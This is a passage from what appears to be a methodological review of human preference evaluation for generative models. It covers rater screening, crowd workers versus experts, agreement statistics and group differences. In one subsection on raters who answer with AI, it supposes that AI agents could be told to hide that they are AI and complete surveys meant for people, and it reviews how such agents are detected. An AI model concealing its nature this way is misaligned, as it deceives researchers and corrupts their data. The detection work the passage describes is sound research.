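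The coders, human or machine, may also have misread some papers. Mei's team measured agreement on only five papers. On yes-or-no questions, its coders matched the agreed answers 81 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.51, but the team's sample paragraph of good reporting gives 73 per cent and 0.54 for the same exercise. The team also used a language model to label the papers its coders had not read. The model was right only half the time about whether a paper included guidelines, so the team reported the model's answers only for questions on which it was more than 75 per cent accurate.

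Kunilovskaya's audit depends much more on a language model. Gemini-3.1-Pro reached an alpha of 0.606 against labels that people had settled by discussion. Two people working independently reached 0.585, so the model did about as well as a person. But people did badly on some questions, with an alpha of 0.19 on whether a team had filtered out poor answers. The test set was also easier than the literature as a whole, because the researchers dropped 20 of its 61 papers when they could not agree on how many annotation tasks a paper contained or found its structure too complicated.

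At least one of the published figures must be wrong. A table in the audit lists 99.9 per cent of tasks from 2018 to 2021 as reporting an agreement value, but about two-thirds of those tasks had no agreement coefficient. This looks like a software error, so the 40 per cent in the table above is based on the count of coefficients.

The choice of papers is a smaller problem. Kunilovskaya's team searched titles and abstracts for 34 phrases such as "human evaluation" and "crowdworker", which favours papers that emphasise their human data. To check for this bias, the team ran the same extraction on a random sample of 3,000 papers. Where the two sets differed significantly, the average difference was 5 percentage points, though a few differences reached 16 or 18. The researchers accept that they may have overestimated the reporting rates.

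Because of these weaknesses, the percentages are approximate, and a gap of a few points between fields is weak evidence of a real difference. The most extreme results are less affected. Confidence intervals would still be rare in language papers if coding errors had shifted the figure by five or ten points, and such errors are unlikely to have hidden a common practice of power analysis.

### Why LLM judges make the human data more important

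Missing details about human evaluation still matter because many papers still use it, even as LLM judges have become common. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used several language models to extract evaluation methods from 14,171 conference papers, then analysed the 3,334 that dealt with the study's main text-generation tasks. The share of these papers with human evaluation fell from 51 per cent in 2020 to 43 per cent in 2025, while the share with LLM judges rose from less than 1 per cent before 2023 to 46 per cent in 2025.

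However, among papers on longer texts in the data of Mei and colleagues, the number with human evaluation nearly doubled, from 446 in 2023 to 872 in 2025. Their share fell because the total grew even faster, from 731 to 2,018. In the data of Yang and colleagues, papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to include human evaluation, after allowing for year, task and conference. These figures don't support the idea that LLM judges are simply replacing human raters. Perhaps teams that evaluate thoroughly tend to use both.

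LLM judges need checking against human raters, but most papers that use one report no such check. Of the 679 papers with an LLM judge in Yang's data, only 254 (37 per cent) reported a comparison with human ratings. Another 179 used both kinds of evaluation but did not report how well they matched, although about three-quarters of these papers used at least one criterion for both. The remaining 246 had no human evaluation.

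Yang's team read 70 of the papers and collected their comparisons of LLM judges with human raters by criterion. The judges correlated moderately well with the raters on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. An LLM judge that passes a test on overall quality may therefore be unreliable on more specific criteria.

Such a correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how well the human raters agreed with one another. The contractors who judged InstructGPT gave the same answer about 73 per cent of the time, so an LLM judge that matched one of them at that rate would do about as well as a second contractor. The same rate would be a bad result on a question where people agree 95 per cent of the time. More than half of the papers in Mei's sample gave no agreement figure, and the team noticed no obvious improvement in reporting among studies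 that used people to check an LLM judge.

Mistakes in the human data can also spread further than they used to. In an ordinary preference study, a badly chosen group of raters distorts one result. But if a team uses 200 of those raters' judgements to approve an LLM judge, and then has it compare models on 100,000 outputs, the raters' peculiarities may affect every comparison. Readers of the later results would need to know who the raters were and what question they answered, and would have to look for this in the paper that first tested the judge.

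## Recruiting and screening raters

Language research has come to rely less on crowd workers, who do small paid jobs through a website. In data from Kunilovskaya and colleagues, which cover dataset building as well as evaluation, crowd workers' share of annotation tasks fell from 47 per cent in 2018–2021 to 25 per cent in 2022–2025. The share done by other specified groups, such as students, hired assistants and experts, rose from 32 to 53 per cent, and the share done by the papers' own authors rose from 7 to 11 per cent. Experiments that compare groups of raters suggest good reasons to move away from open crowdsourcing, but every group has its own biases.

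### What each group is good for

Authors and their colleagues know the task well, so they are useful for trying out the questions and spotting technical faults, but they are a poor choice for the final comparison because they want the new model to win. Hiding the models' names only partly solves this, since someone who has seen thousands of pictures from one generator may recognise its lighting or the way it draws hands. Suppose two models are equally good, but a fifth of the votes come from people who recognise the new model and always vote for it. The choice of raters alone then raises its expected win rate from 50 per cent to 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60 per cent.

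Kunilovskaya and colleagues suspect that researchers evaluating models often do the rating themselves without disclosing it in their papers. But at WMT, a yearly competition for translation systems, the competitors openly supplied the ratings until 2016, according to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021).

Students are easy to brief in person, but those from the researchers' own laboratory may know the project, and those who study AI probably notice different things from the general public. Students can also cost less than crowd workers once unusable answers are excluded. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples and local students $68.75. But the researchers had to discard the answers of 23 of the 41 crowd workers and still pay them, which raised the crowd workers'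 cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. The students were also more accurate than the crowd workers who called themselves experts in English.

Open crowdsourcing sites collect ratings quickly, and most raters on them have no stake in the result. Otani and colleagues collected 15,000 ratings of images from 148 people in 30 hours. But many raters on these sites work quickly and have no relevant training. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a review of evaluation methods for generated text, reports that crowd workers tend to judge a text more by its form than its content. It also cites a finding that they struggle to assess whether a summary is useful or repetitive, and that experts should judge those qualities.

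Managed contractors, such as those who judged InstructGPT's outputs, can receive training and ask questions. But they also learn the developer's idea of a good answer, so their votes measure how well a model meets the developer's guidelines, which may differ from what users like.

Domain experts catch errors that others miss, such as a wrong dose in a medical answer. They are scarce, so many studies use only a few, and one rater's habits can noticeably affect the result. Experts also suit some claims better than others. Professional illustrators can judge whether a picture is well composed, but a paper claiming that ordinary users prefer its pictures needs votes from them.

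### How screening changed a realism score by a point

Researchers on a crowdsourcing site can use filters to restrict which workers see a job. Otani and colleagues tested how much these filters matter on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used 200 captioned pictures, 100 of them real photographs and 100 generated by Stable Diffusion. Three workers rated each picture from 1 to 5 for realism and for its match to the caption, at 4 cents per picture. No worker could rate more than 40 pictures. The team posted the same job four times on the same day, changing only the filters.

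All four groups were adults who had agreed to see potentially offensive content. The experience filter required workers to have completed more than 5,000 tasks, with clients approving at least 99 per cent. The location filter admitted workers in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The skills test had three simple questions about image quality and matching text to pictures. Amazon grants "Master" status to workers who perform well.

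| Filters | Alpha, realism | Alpha, match | Median seconds per picture | Realism, generated | Realism, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.11 | 0.10 | 12 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Experience, location | 0.39 | 0.26 | 16 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| Experience, location, skills test | 0.37 | 0.40 | 20 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| Master status | 0.53 | 0.44 | 25 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

Adding the location filter lowered the generated pictures' realism score from 3.81 to 2.83, although the pictures and the question were the same. That drop is slightly larger than the difference between Stable Diffusion and CogView2 in the team's main study. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the teams screened their raters in the same way.

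The group with only the experience filter was probably not paying much attention. Its members worked fastest, agreed with each other least, and gave nearly everything a high score. Differences in taste can also lower agreement, but they don't explain why the slower groups agreed more about the same pictures.

All four groups rated real photographs higher than generated ones, but the gap ranged from 0.97 points with the experience filter to 1.93 with Master workers. Two similar generators would be harder to rank using the group recruited with the experience filter, because inattentive raters obscure small differences.

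The experiment tested each set of filters only once, so part of the change may come from who happened to take the job. Workers can fake their location with a virtual private network (VPN), and many residents of the United States do not use English as their main language. Scores from Master workers were not fully stable. Stable Diffusion's realism score was 2.65 in this test and 3.09 in the main study, which also used Master workers but had different captions, slightly higher pay and a higher limit on pictures per worker. Otani's team still chose the Master filter for its main study because agreement was high and the work didn't take longer overall. The skills test left so few available workers that collecting the ratings became slow.

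### Crowd workers and English teachers

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) reports a similar experiment with text, including repeat runs on different days. Reddit users and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, wrote stories of at most 150 words in response to 200 short prompts from Reddit. Three raters scored each story from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

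The team posted the job with the human stories on three different days, using the same filters but new workers each time. Other groups of workers rated the GPT-2 stories, either alone or beside a human story for the same prompt. Three English teachers used the same interface to rate the human stories, then the GPT-2 stories a week later. Neither the workers nor the teachers knew that a machine had written some of the stories.

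| Raters | Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, day 1 | Human | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Workers, day 2 | Human | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Workers, day 3 | Human | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Workers | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, side by side | Human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Workers, side by side | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
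| Teachers | Human | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

A paper using the day 1 workers could have reported that GPT-2's stories were slightly more likable than human ones, but the day 2 workers rated the human stories much more likable. The teachers saw a large difference in coherence, relevance and likability, and a negligible one in grammar. Three certified teachers from the freelance site Upwork reached the same result.

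In the side-by-side rows, ordinary workers saw both kinds of story together and also rated the human ones clearly higher, which suggests that the job doesn't require experts. The teachers had an advantage unrelated to their training, because the same three people rated both sets and could apply one standard. The workers who rated stories separately were different people each time, and most rated only one or two, while the teachers said they needed 10 to 20 to settle on a standard. Most preference studies avoid this particular problem by showing raters both outputs.

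The paper's text also overstates how differently the two groups rated GPT-2's coherence. It compares the teachers' score of 3.73 with a score of 4.11 from the workers, but the workers gave 4.11 to human stories on day 1 and 3.82 to GPT-2. The two groups disagreed much more about GPT-2's relevance, which the teachers rated 2.54 and the workers 3.44.

But showing texts side by side doesn't make people read them. Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between a worker's submissions, because Amazon's timer keeps running while workers have several jobs open. Amazon recorded an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker who had actually spent 22. On average, 42 per cent of the ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds, and in one run 72 per cent did. Raising the required approval rate to 99 per cent made little difference, because clients rarely reject work and so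 almost all workers have a high approval rate.

Rating 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with the teachers and $262.50 with the Upwork group.

### Crowd workers and professional translators

Freitag and colleagues made a larger comparison of experts and crowd workers, using ten sets of English-to-German translations and ten sets of Chinese-to-English translations from WMT's 2020 competition, including some by human translators. Crowd workers and professional translators scored the sentences on the same scale from 0 to 6, and other professionals marked each error and its severity.

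For English to German, the crowd's average scores for the ten sets of translations ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, a range about four times as wide. The professionals also ranked all the human translations above all the machine translations in both language pairs. For Chinese to English, the crowd ranked a machine system first, with 5.11, and the two human translations second and seventh. The professionals gave those human translations 4.34 and 4.29, and no machine system more than 4.03. Each sentence had three professional ratings but only one from the crowd. Extra ratings make the averages more precise but should not spread them further apart.

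The ratings of one human translation show that the crowd had a bias as well as random error. Its translators deliberately paraphrased the text with unusual wording. The professionals ranked it third of ten, behind only the other human translations, but the crowd ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easy to check. Adding more crowd workers would not have fixed this, since they would probably have had the same preference.

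The paper's abstract contrasts these results with a ranking by "WMT crowd workers", but that description is only partly right. For English to German, the official WMT raters were researchers and translators, and they ranked the paraphrased translation last, so the raters' background doesn't fully explain the difference. The official WMT evaluation also collected fewer than half as many ratings as there were sentences and used a different scale.

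These experiments used models that are now outdated, so they probably understate how hard it is to judge current output. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warned that the studies supporting crowd evaluation had used older, worse translation systems. Better systems make errors that are harder to notice.

A newer study supports the doubts about crowd workers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested preregistered hypotheses by having 165 crowd workers in the United States each label 20 texts from published studies. The crowd workers agreed with the original human coders less than the coders agreed with one another, and less than language models did. However, labelling texts by fixed rules differs from choosing the better of two outputs, and there seems to be no equally careful recent comparison for preference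 votes.

### Raters who answer with AI

If raters ask a chatbot which output is better, a human preference study partly becomes a study with an LLM judge, without the researchers knowing. There is good evidence that people on paid survey sites use AI, but nearly all of it concerns written answers.

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 150 people on Prolific, a site for research participants, and 100 on Mechanical Turk about drones and privacy (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). Their software logged typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They counted as an AI user anyone who seemed to have written at least one answer with AI, even if only to improve the grammar. The share of AI users ranged from under 10 per cent on Prolific to over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. All the participants had approval rates above 98 per cent, so filtering by approval rate, a standard screen,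 had not kept AI users out.

Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and their groups had only about 50 people each. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a summer 2024 survey in which about a third of Prolific participants reported using language models for open-ended questions. That survey asked about habits, whereas Xu and Malkin looked for traces of AI use in specific answers, so the lower figure doesn't show that AI use on Prolific has fallen.

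Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use. That share may be too high because the survey probably attracted researchers who were already worried about the issue, or too low because some researchers may have missed AI answers in their data.

Raters have less reason to use a chatbot when they only have to click on a preference, because choosing at random takes less effort than copying two long answers into another window. The larger risk for preference studies is an AI agent that operates the browser and completes the whole job. Copies of one model would tend to give the same answers, so agreement could rise as agents replace human raters, which could mislead researchers who use agreement to judge quality.

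Xu and Malkin found no AI agents among their participants, but they collected their data before such tools were widely available. When they tested agents from three companies, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. However, someone who wants to be paid for an agent's work has an incentive to tell it to hide that it is AI and complete the survey.

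Ordinary attention checks, such as "select disagree for this option", no longer separate people from language models, which answer them easily. Models can also pass some psychological tests that researchers designed to expose them. Software that detects machine-written text has had mixed results. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that detectors easily caught simple AI use but did little better than guessing against agents that kept up one consistent persona throughout a survey.

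The agents still behaved differently from people. A simple method that combined several behavioural signs beat the best existing detector by an average of 0.14 in AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random AI answer as more suspicious than a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5.

Records of typing and pasting are useful for checking written answers but give little information about clicks. Questions that require watching a video have worked better against agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), which recruited people on Prolific, cites a test in which 98 per cent of Prolific participants passed a video check, compared with 17 per cent of 240 agent runs. The cited manuscript dates from March 2026, and agents have improved since, so their pass rate is probably higher now.

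Choosing the site carefully is a simpler safeguard, since AI use differs greatly between Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Asking raters not to use AI is easy, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Xu and Malkin saw no AI use on Prolific after such a request, but they had seen little before it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but made the answers worse. When a study depends on real human taste, supervised sessions are the safest option, though they limit the number of raters.

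### Pay, attention checks and exclusions

Many sites pay per task, which rewards speed. At Otani's rate of 4 cents per picture, a worker who took the median time of the least attentive group would earn about $12 an hour, while one who took the median time of the Master group would earn less than $6. *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (2021) cites average earnings on Mechanical Turk of $2 to $5 an hour. Teams can avoid paying so little by timing a small trial and basing the rate on those times.

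Better pay is fair to workers, but it doesn't guarantee careful work. Karpinska and colleagues set a rate that paid at least $14 an hour to someone who spent 50 to 55 seconds on each story, but many workers rushed anyway. Xu and Malkin paid the equivalent of $15 an hour. Neither team varied the rate to test whether higher pay would have made workers more careful.

An attention check is a question that any careful rater should get right. A preference study can include a pair in which one output is obviously broken, or repeat a pair with left and right swapped. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), a paper on generating text, used only Master workers, put a check in every task and threw out answers that failed it. *In BLOOM* (2023) had raters of Chinese song lyrics summarise each lyric and pick "I can read Chinese" from a list of otherwise negative statements. *COMPASS* (2022) cites an earlier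 study in which Mechanical Turk workers did little better than guessing on a hidden test question. A rater who passes every check may still lack the knowledge to judge the real outputs.

Random clicking has a predictable effect on a preference study. If a share r of the votes are random and the other raters have a preference margin of δ, the expected margin is

observed margin = (1 − r) × δ

If 42% of votes are random, a true margin of 10 points shrinks to 5.8. Random votes make a win look smaller but don't create one on average, provided that each model appears equally often on the left and right. Removing careless raters is therefore reasonable and should usually increase the winner's lead.

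Researchers can bias the result by choosing which raters to remove after seeing the votes. Suppose a new model wins 520 of 1,000 votes. The 95 per cent interval is about 49 to 55 per cent, so the study is inconclusive. The team then decides that some raters were too fast and drops their 100 votes, of which the new model had won 35. The model now has 485 of 900 votes, or 53.9 per cent, with an interval of about 51 to 57 per cent, and the team can report a significant win. A cut-off of 30 seconds instead of 40 might have changed the result. Researchers who repeated published language studies have found improper exclusions.

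Researchers can prevent this by writing down the rule before they collect votes. It should specify the checks, the minimum time, the number of failures allowed, and whether a failure removes one answer or everything from that rater. A fixed rule is harder to apply to suspected AI use, because the signs are uncertain and an honest rater may look suspicious. Velutharambath and colleagues advise researchers to publish their exclusion criteria and compare the results before and after filtering. If removing the suspicious raters changes the winner, the paper should report both results.

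## When raters disagree: error or difference of taste

Screening removes some disagreement between raters, but careful raters still often disagree about which output is better, because they make mistakes or have different tastes. Krippendorff's alpha can't separate these causes, and a low alpha doesn't mean the study's overall result is unstable.

### How alpha is calculated

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form of alpha:

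α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. If two raters vote on each pair of outputs, D_o is the share of pairs on which they chose differently. D_e is the probability that two answers drawn at random from all the answers, without replacement, will differ. With n answers, a for the new model and b for the other model, that probability is 2ab / (n(n − 1)).

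The table shows two invented studies, each with ten pairs and two raters.

| | Close contest | One-sided contest |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters choose the new model | 4 pairs | 8 pairs |
| Both choose the rival | 4 pairs | 0 pairs |
| Raters differ | 2 pairs | 2 pairs |
| D_o | 2/10 = 0.20 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Answers for the new model and the rival | 10 and 10 | 18 and 2 |
| D_e | 2 × 10 × 10 / (20 × 19) = 0.53 | 2 × 18 × 2 / (20 × 19) = 0.19 |
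| Alpha | 0.62 | −0.06 |

The raters agree on 80 per cent of pairs in both studies. But in the study where one model usually wins, two answers drawn at random from all the answers would agree 81 per cent of the time, so alpha is slightly below zero even if the raters were perfectly careful.

Alpha also depends on how researchers record the votes. If they recorded "left" or "right" instead of the model's name, and the new model appeared on each side equally often, the one-sided study would have about ten answers of each kind. Its alpha would rise to about 0.62, even though nobody's vote had changed.

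For ratings on a numerical scale, D_o and D_e can be average squared differences, as in the R package *krippendorffsalpha*. A pair of ratings of 1 and 5 then counts as sixteen times as much disagreement as a pair of 4 and 5.

Journals often expect an inter-rater reliability coefficient of at least 0.6. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, consider that unreasonable for subjective tasks and give 0.3 to 0.5 as the typical range for evaluations of preference or user satisfaction.

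### Why the average can be stable anyway

*WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) compared six video generators on 50 prompts, which gave 750 pairs of videos. Seven raters cast 2,696 votes and could not declare a tie. Raters who judged the same pair agreed 66.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from random votes, and alpha was 0.273.

The votes still produced a fairly clear ranking. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength p and sets the probability that system i beats system j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). On their scale, Veo 3.1 Fast scored 1614 and Kling v2.6 Pro 1572. Three models scored between 1462 and 1518, and Wan 2.1 1.3B came last with 1355. By these scores, Veo would win about 82 per cent of votes against Wan, while the best of the middle three would win only 58 per cent against the worst of them.

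Inbasekar and colleagues treat the middle three models as tied because their intervals overlap, but the published interval for Wan v2.2 (1500 to 1538) is entirely above the one for Hunyuan v1.5 (1443 to 1482). Still, the intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that all votes are independent, so it's safer to call the three models tied.

The ranking is steadier than individual votes because each pair of models received about 180 votes, and many individual differences cancelled out. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much averaging helps. If a single rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

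R_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Reliability here means roughly how well the results would match those from another set of raters from the same pool. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) checked the formula that predicts the reliability of averaged ratings from that of single ratings. They repeated a study twice, with 13 people rating the similarity of each of 353 pairs of words. Between the two runs, single ratings had an alpha of 0.574 and averages of 13 ratings had an alpha of 0.940, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts. They recommend reporting the reliability of single ratings, which describes the rating process, along with that of the averages, which researchers actually use.

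WorldJen had an average of 3.6 votes per pair of videos. With r = 0.273, the formula gives a reliability of 0.57 for the combined verdict on a pair, and reaching 0.9 would take about 24 votes per pair. These figures are rough, because the formula applies to averages of numerical ratings and has no known equivalent for majority votes. They also apply only to single pairs. The ranking of the models is more stable because it also averages over 50 prompts.

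Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *TRIG*, estimated the reliability of a whole ranking. Their 24 participants made 200 comparisons each, or 4,800 in all, and chose the image with the more realistic surface texture or called a tie. The images came from eight generators and two collections of real photographs. The researchers split the participants at random into two groups of 12, ranked the image sources separately in each group, and correlated the two rankings. Over 2,000 such splits, the median correlation was 0.917. Since each group was half the study, the full study has k = 2:

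2 × 0.917 / (1 + 0.917) = 0.957

TRIG's participants judged different random pairs, and very few images appeared more than once, so inter-rater agreement could hardly be measured. The ranking was still stable.

Even with a reliability of 0.957, some models may be ranked in the wrong order. Real photographs ranked clearly above all the generators, which made part of the ranking easy to reproduce. For the generators alone, the estimated reliability was 0.937, and many of their intervals overlapped. Raters showed few consistent preferences between generators. One was for DiT over StyleGAN-XL, but 44 of those 102 comparisons were ties.

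### A different pool can give a different answer

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that any added raters are like the existing ones. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the formula to a panel of LLM judges from different companies and treats the result as an upper bound for this reason. In WorldJen, three people, one of them a co-author, cast 2,250 of the 2,696 votes. More votes from those three would make the ranking more precise, but it would still mostly reflect their tastes.

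To test what happens when the pool of raters changes, Wong and colleagues had raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur label emotions in the same videos of faces, using the same platform and form. To measure agreement between cities, they again calculated one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but compared only raters from different cities.

For "contentment", agreement was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but −0.03 between them. A researcher in either city would have seen reasonable agreement and no sign that the other city's raters were applying the label to different faces. Adding raters in each city would only have made two conflicting averages more precise. For "sadness", by contrast, agreement between Mexico City and Budapest was 0.47, close to the 0.51 within Mexico City and 0.52 within Budapest.

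Low agreement between pools can also come from noise within them. For "awe", agreement between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but agreement within each city was only 0.12. Wong and colleagues correct for this by dividing the agreement between cities by the geometric mean of the agreement within each. This gives 0.69, so the two cities' average ratings were probably fairly similar. Labelling emotions is a different task from choosing between outputs, but a preference study in a single country carries the same risk.

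### Carelessness, unclear questions, close calls and taste

Careless raters should disagree with themselves as well as with others. One WorldJen rater, the co-author, judged all 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer 89.7 per cent of the time. If all seven raters had been that consistent and shared the same taste, they would have agreed with each other about 90 per cent of the time. They agreed only 66.9 per cent of the time, which suggests that their tastes differed. However, a co-author has good reason to be careful and may have remembered some videos, so the other six could have been less consistent.

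Pairs of similar quality also make raters inconsistent, since a rater who sees no difference has to guess. In WorldJen, each rater marked between 17 and 44 per cent of their choices as only "slightly better". Guessing on such pairs lowers agreement even when everyone has the same taste.

Raters can disagree because unclear instructions lead them to answer different questions. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked two panels of five professional designers to judge graphic designs from four image generators and to mark each image as having no, minor or major "hallucinations", meaning elements that did not follow from the prompt. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.14 in one panel and 0.17 in the other. But on more than half of the images, the designers differed only over whether a fault was minor or absent. The share of images marked as major failures ranged from 3 to 26 per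 cent across designers. They seem to have drawn the lines between categories in different places, which a clearer definition might partly fix.

Raters can also disagree because they like different things, even when they understand the question and can see the difference between the outputs. Clearer instructions won't remove that disagreement, and researchers shouldn't want them to if the aim is to learn what people like.

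### How TASTE tested for factions

Zhu and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart using the designers' rankings. Five designers compared the four generators' images for 80 prompts on nine criteria, such as colour harmony and typography. For each criterion, the researchers turned each designer's choices into a ranking. They then calculated three statistics.

Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are. Four images form six pairs, so tau is the number of pairs that two designers ranked in the same order minus the number they ranked in opposite orders, all divided by six. The majority share is the proportion of the five designers who preferred the more popular image in a given pair. The last statistic is how often the majority's preferences formed a cycle, with most designers preferring A to B, most preferring B to C, and most preferring C to A.

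Random rankings would also produce some cycles. The researchers expected fewer if the whole panel shared a weak taste, and more if it contained factions with conflicting tastes. For comparison, they calculated the same statistics for published rankings of sushi, films and photo-style generated images.

| | Average tau | Average majority share | Prompts with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rankings | 0 | 0.69 | 21% |
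| Graphic design, nine criteria | 0.10 to 0.22 | 0.72 to 0.77 | 6% to 15% |
| Sushi | 0.14 | 0.74 | 11% |
| Films | 0.22 | 0.76 | 15% |
| Photo-style images | 0.30 | 0.79 | 6% |

(The paper gives the majority share for random rankings as 0.625, but that is the probability of a three-to-two split. The average share, calculated from the paper's own probabilities, is 0.69.)

The designers agreed slightly more than chance on every criterion. For colour harmony, tau was 0.10, which means that two designers put 55 per cent of image pairs in the same order. Tau was highest, at 0.22, for whether the image contained the text the prompt had asked for, which is a more factual question. Cycles were rarer than chance on all nine criteria, and significantly so on four. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the designers had a weak shared taste with individual variation around it, and that the data ruled out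 factions.

The second part of that conclusion is too strong, because factions don't always produce cycles. If three designers share one ranking and two share another, the majority agrees with the three on every pair, so there is no cycle. TASTE rules out two factions with exactly opposite rankings, since the average tau would be −0.2. But two factions with unrelated tastes and some inconsistency within each could probably produce the low positive values in the table with few cycles.

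Comparing the designers two at a time gives better evidence. In one panel, for all five criteria, the pair that disagreed most included the same designer. In the other panel, one designer was in that pair for three of the four criteria. This looks more like one unusual person in each panel than two camps. Nobody judged the same images twice, so we can't tell whether these two designers had unusual tastes or were less careful. A panel of five is also too small to show how designers in general divide into groups, let alone the public.

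### Differences between countries and age groups

Larger studies have compared groups directly. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening message, received answers from up to four models, and rated the answers on a sliding scale. The researchers used the ratings to rank the models, and the ranking differed between groups. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, while LLaMA-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia and PaLM 2 four places lower in the United States.

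Some of these changes may be due to chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 participants were already very noisy. People also chose their own topics, and the models had different strengths. Zephyr-7B, for instance, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in ordinary ones. But topics can't explain everything, because Kirk and colleagues found that people from different backgrounds who asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists, still had different preferences.

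Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, collected votes from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain on 28 language models. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people and ranked first overall, with an estimated 95.6 per cent probability of being the best. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so a shift of two or three places may reflect a tiny difference in votes. All three work for Prolific, which sells access to study participants and benefits if researchers want more representative samples.

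Other studies suggest that groups can give different scores and still agree on how the options compare. *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of human-like behaviour in chatbots, found large differences between four countries in overall ratings of chatbots, but the behaviours it tested had effects similar to those in an earlier American sample. Demographics may also explain very little of the disagreement between raters. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), most participants slightly preferred a model's outputs after preference training, and no single demographic factor accounted for the differences between participants.

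### What a single win rate means

A win rate from a mixed pool is a weighted average. If a share w of the votes comes from one group, whose win rate for the new model is p₁, and the rest comes from a group with win rate p₂, then

overall win rate = w p₁ + (1 − w) p₂

Suppose younger raters prefer the new model 80 per cent of the time and older raters 30 per cent. If each group casts half the votes, the new model wins with 55 per cent. If younger raters cast only a fifth of the votes, it loses with 40 per cent, even though each group's preferences are the same.

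*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports how often readers preferred AI imitations of 30 authors to imitations by expert human writers. For each author, it pools 9 judgements by readers with formal training in writing and 63 by general readers. General readers therefore account for 87.5 per cent of the judgements, so the pooled figure could clearly favour AI even if every trained reader preferred the human writer.

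The most popular model may not be most people's favourite. In PRISM's American sample, the model people chose most often had a 45 per cent chance of being picked when shown with three random rivals. That is more than the 25 per cent expected by chance but less than a majority, as was COALA's share in its four-way survey.

### When to average and when to report groups

Averaging raters' preferences makes sense when a developer has to release one model to everybody. If the raters resemble the users, the average win rate estimates how often a randomly chosen user would prefer the new model. The average is also often a fair summary of the raters' preferences. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) found that people preferred answers modified to reduce risks 66.8 per cent of the time. It found this preference consistent across diverse populations, though stronger in some groups than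 in others.

Averages can hide a group that the new model serves badly. In simulations with PRISM's American data, Kirk and colleagues let different samples of 100 people choose a model for everybody. All-white samples tended to choose a model that suited the population slightly better on average than the one chosen by representative samples, but it suited non-white people worse.

A lone dissenter may also know something the others don't. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), groups from several countries judged generated images of their own cultures. The only Swiss German in the Swiss group consistently gave lower scores to images that showed Bavarian lederhosen as Swiss dress. Averaging would have dismissed those scores as noise, although they reflected a factual error in the images.

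Studies that claim worldwide appeal, or that depend on local knowledge, should therefore report each group's results separately. *CulturalFrames* did this for images, recruiting 25 to 83 raters in each of ten countries and ranking the models by country. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) applies similar reasoning to training data. Models trained on standard preference data fail to learn some differences between people, so the paper introduces a preference dataset designed to preserve them.

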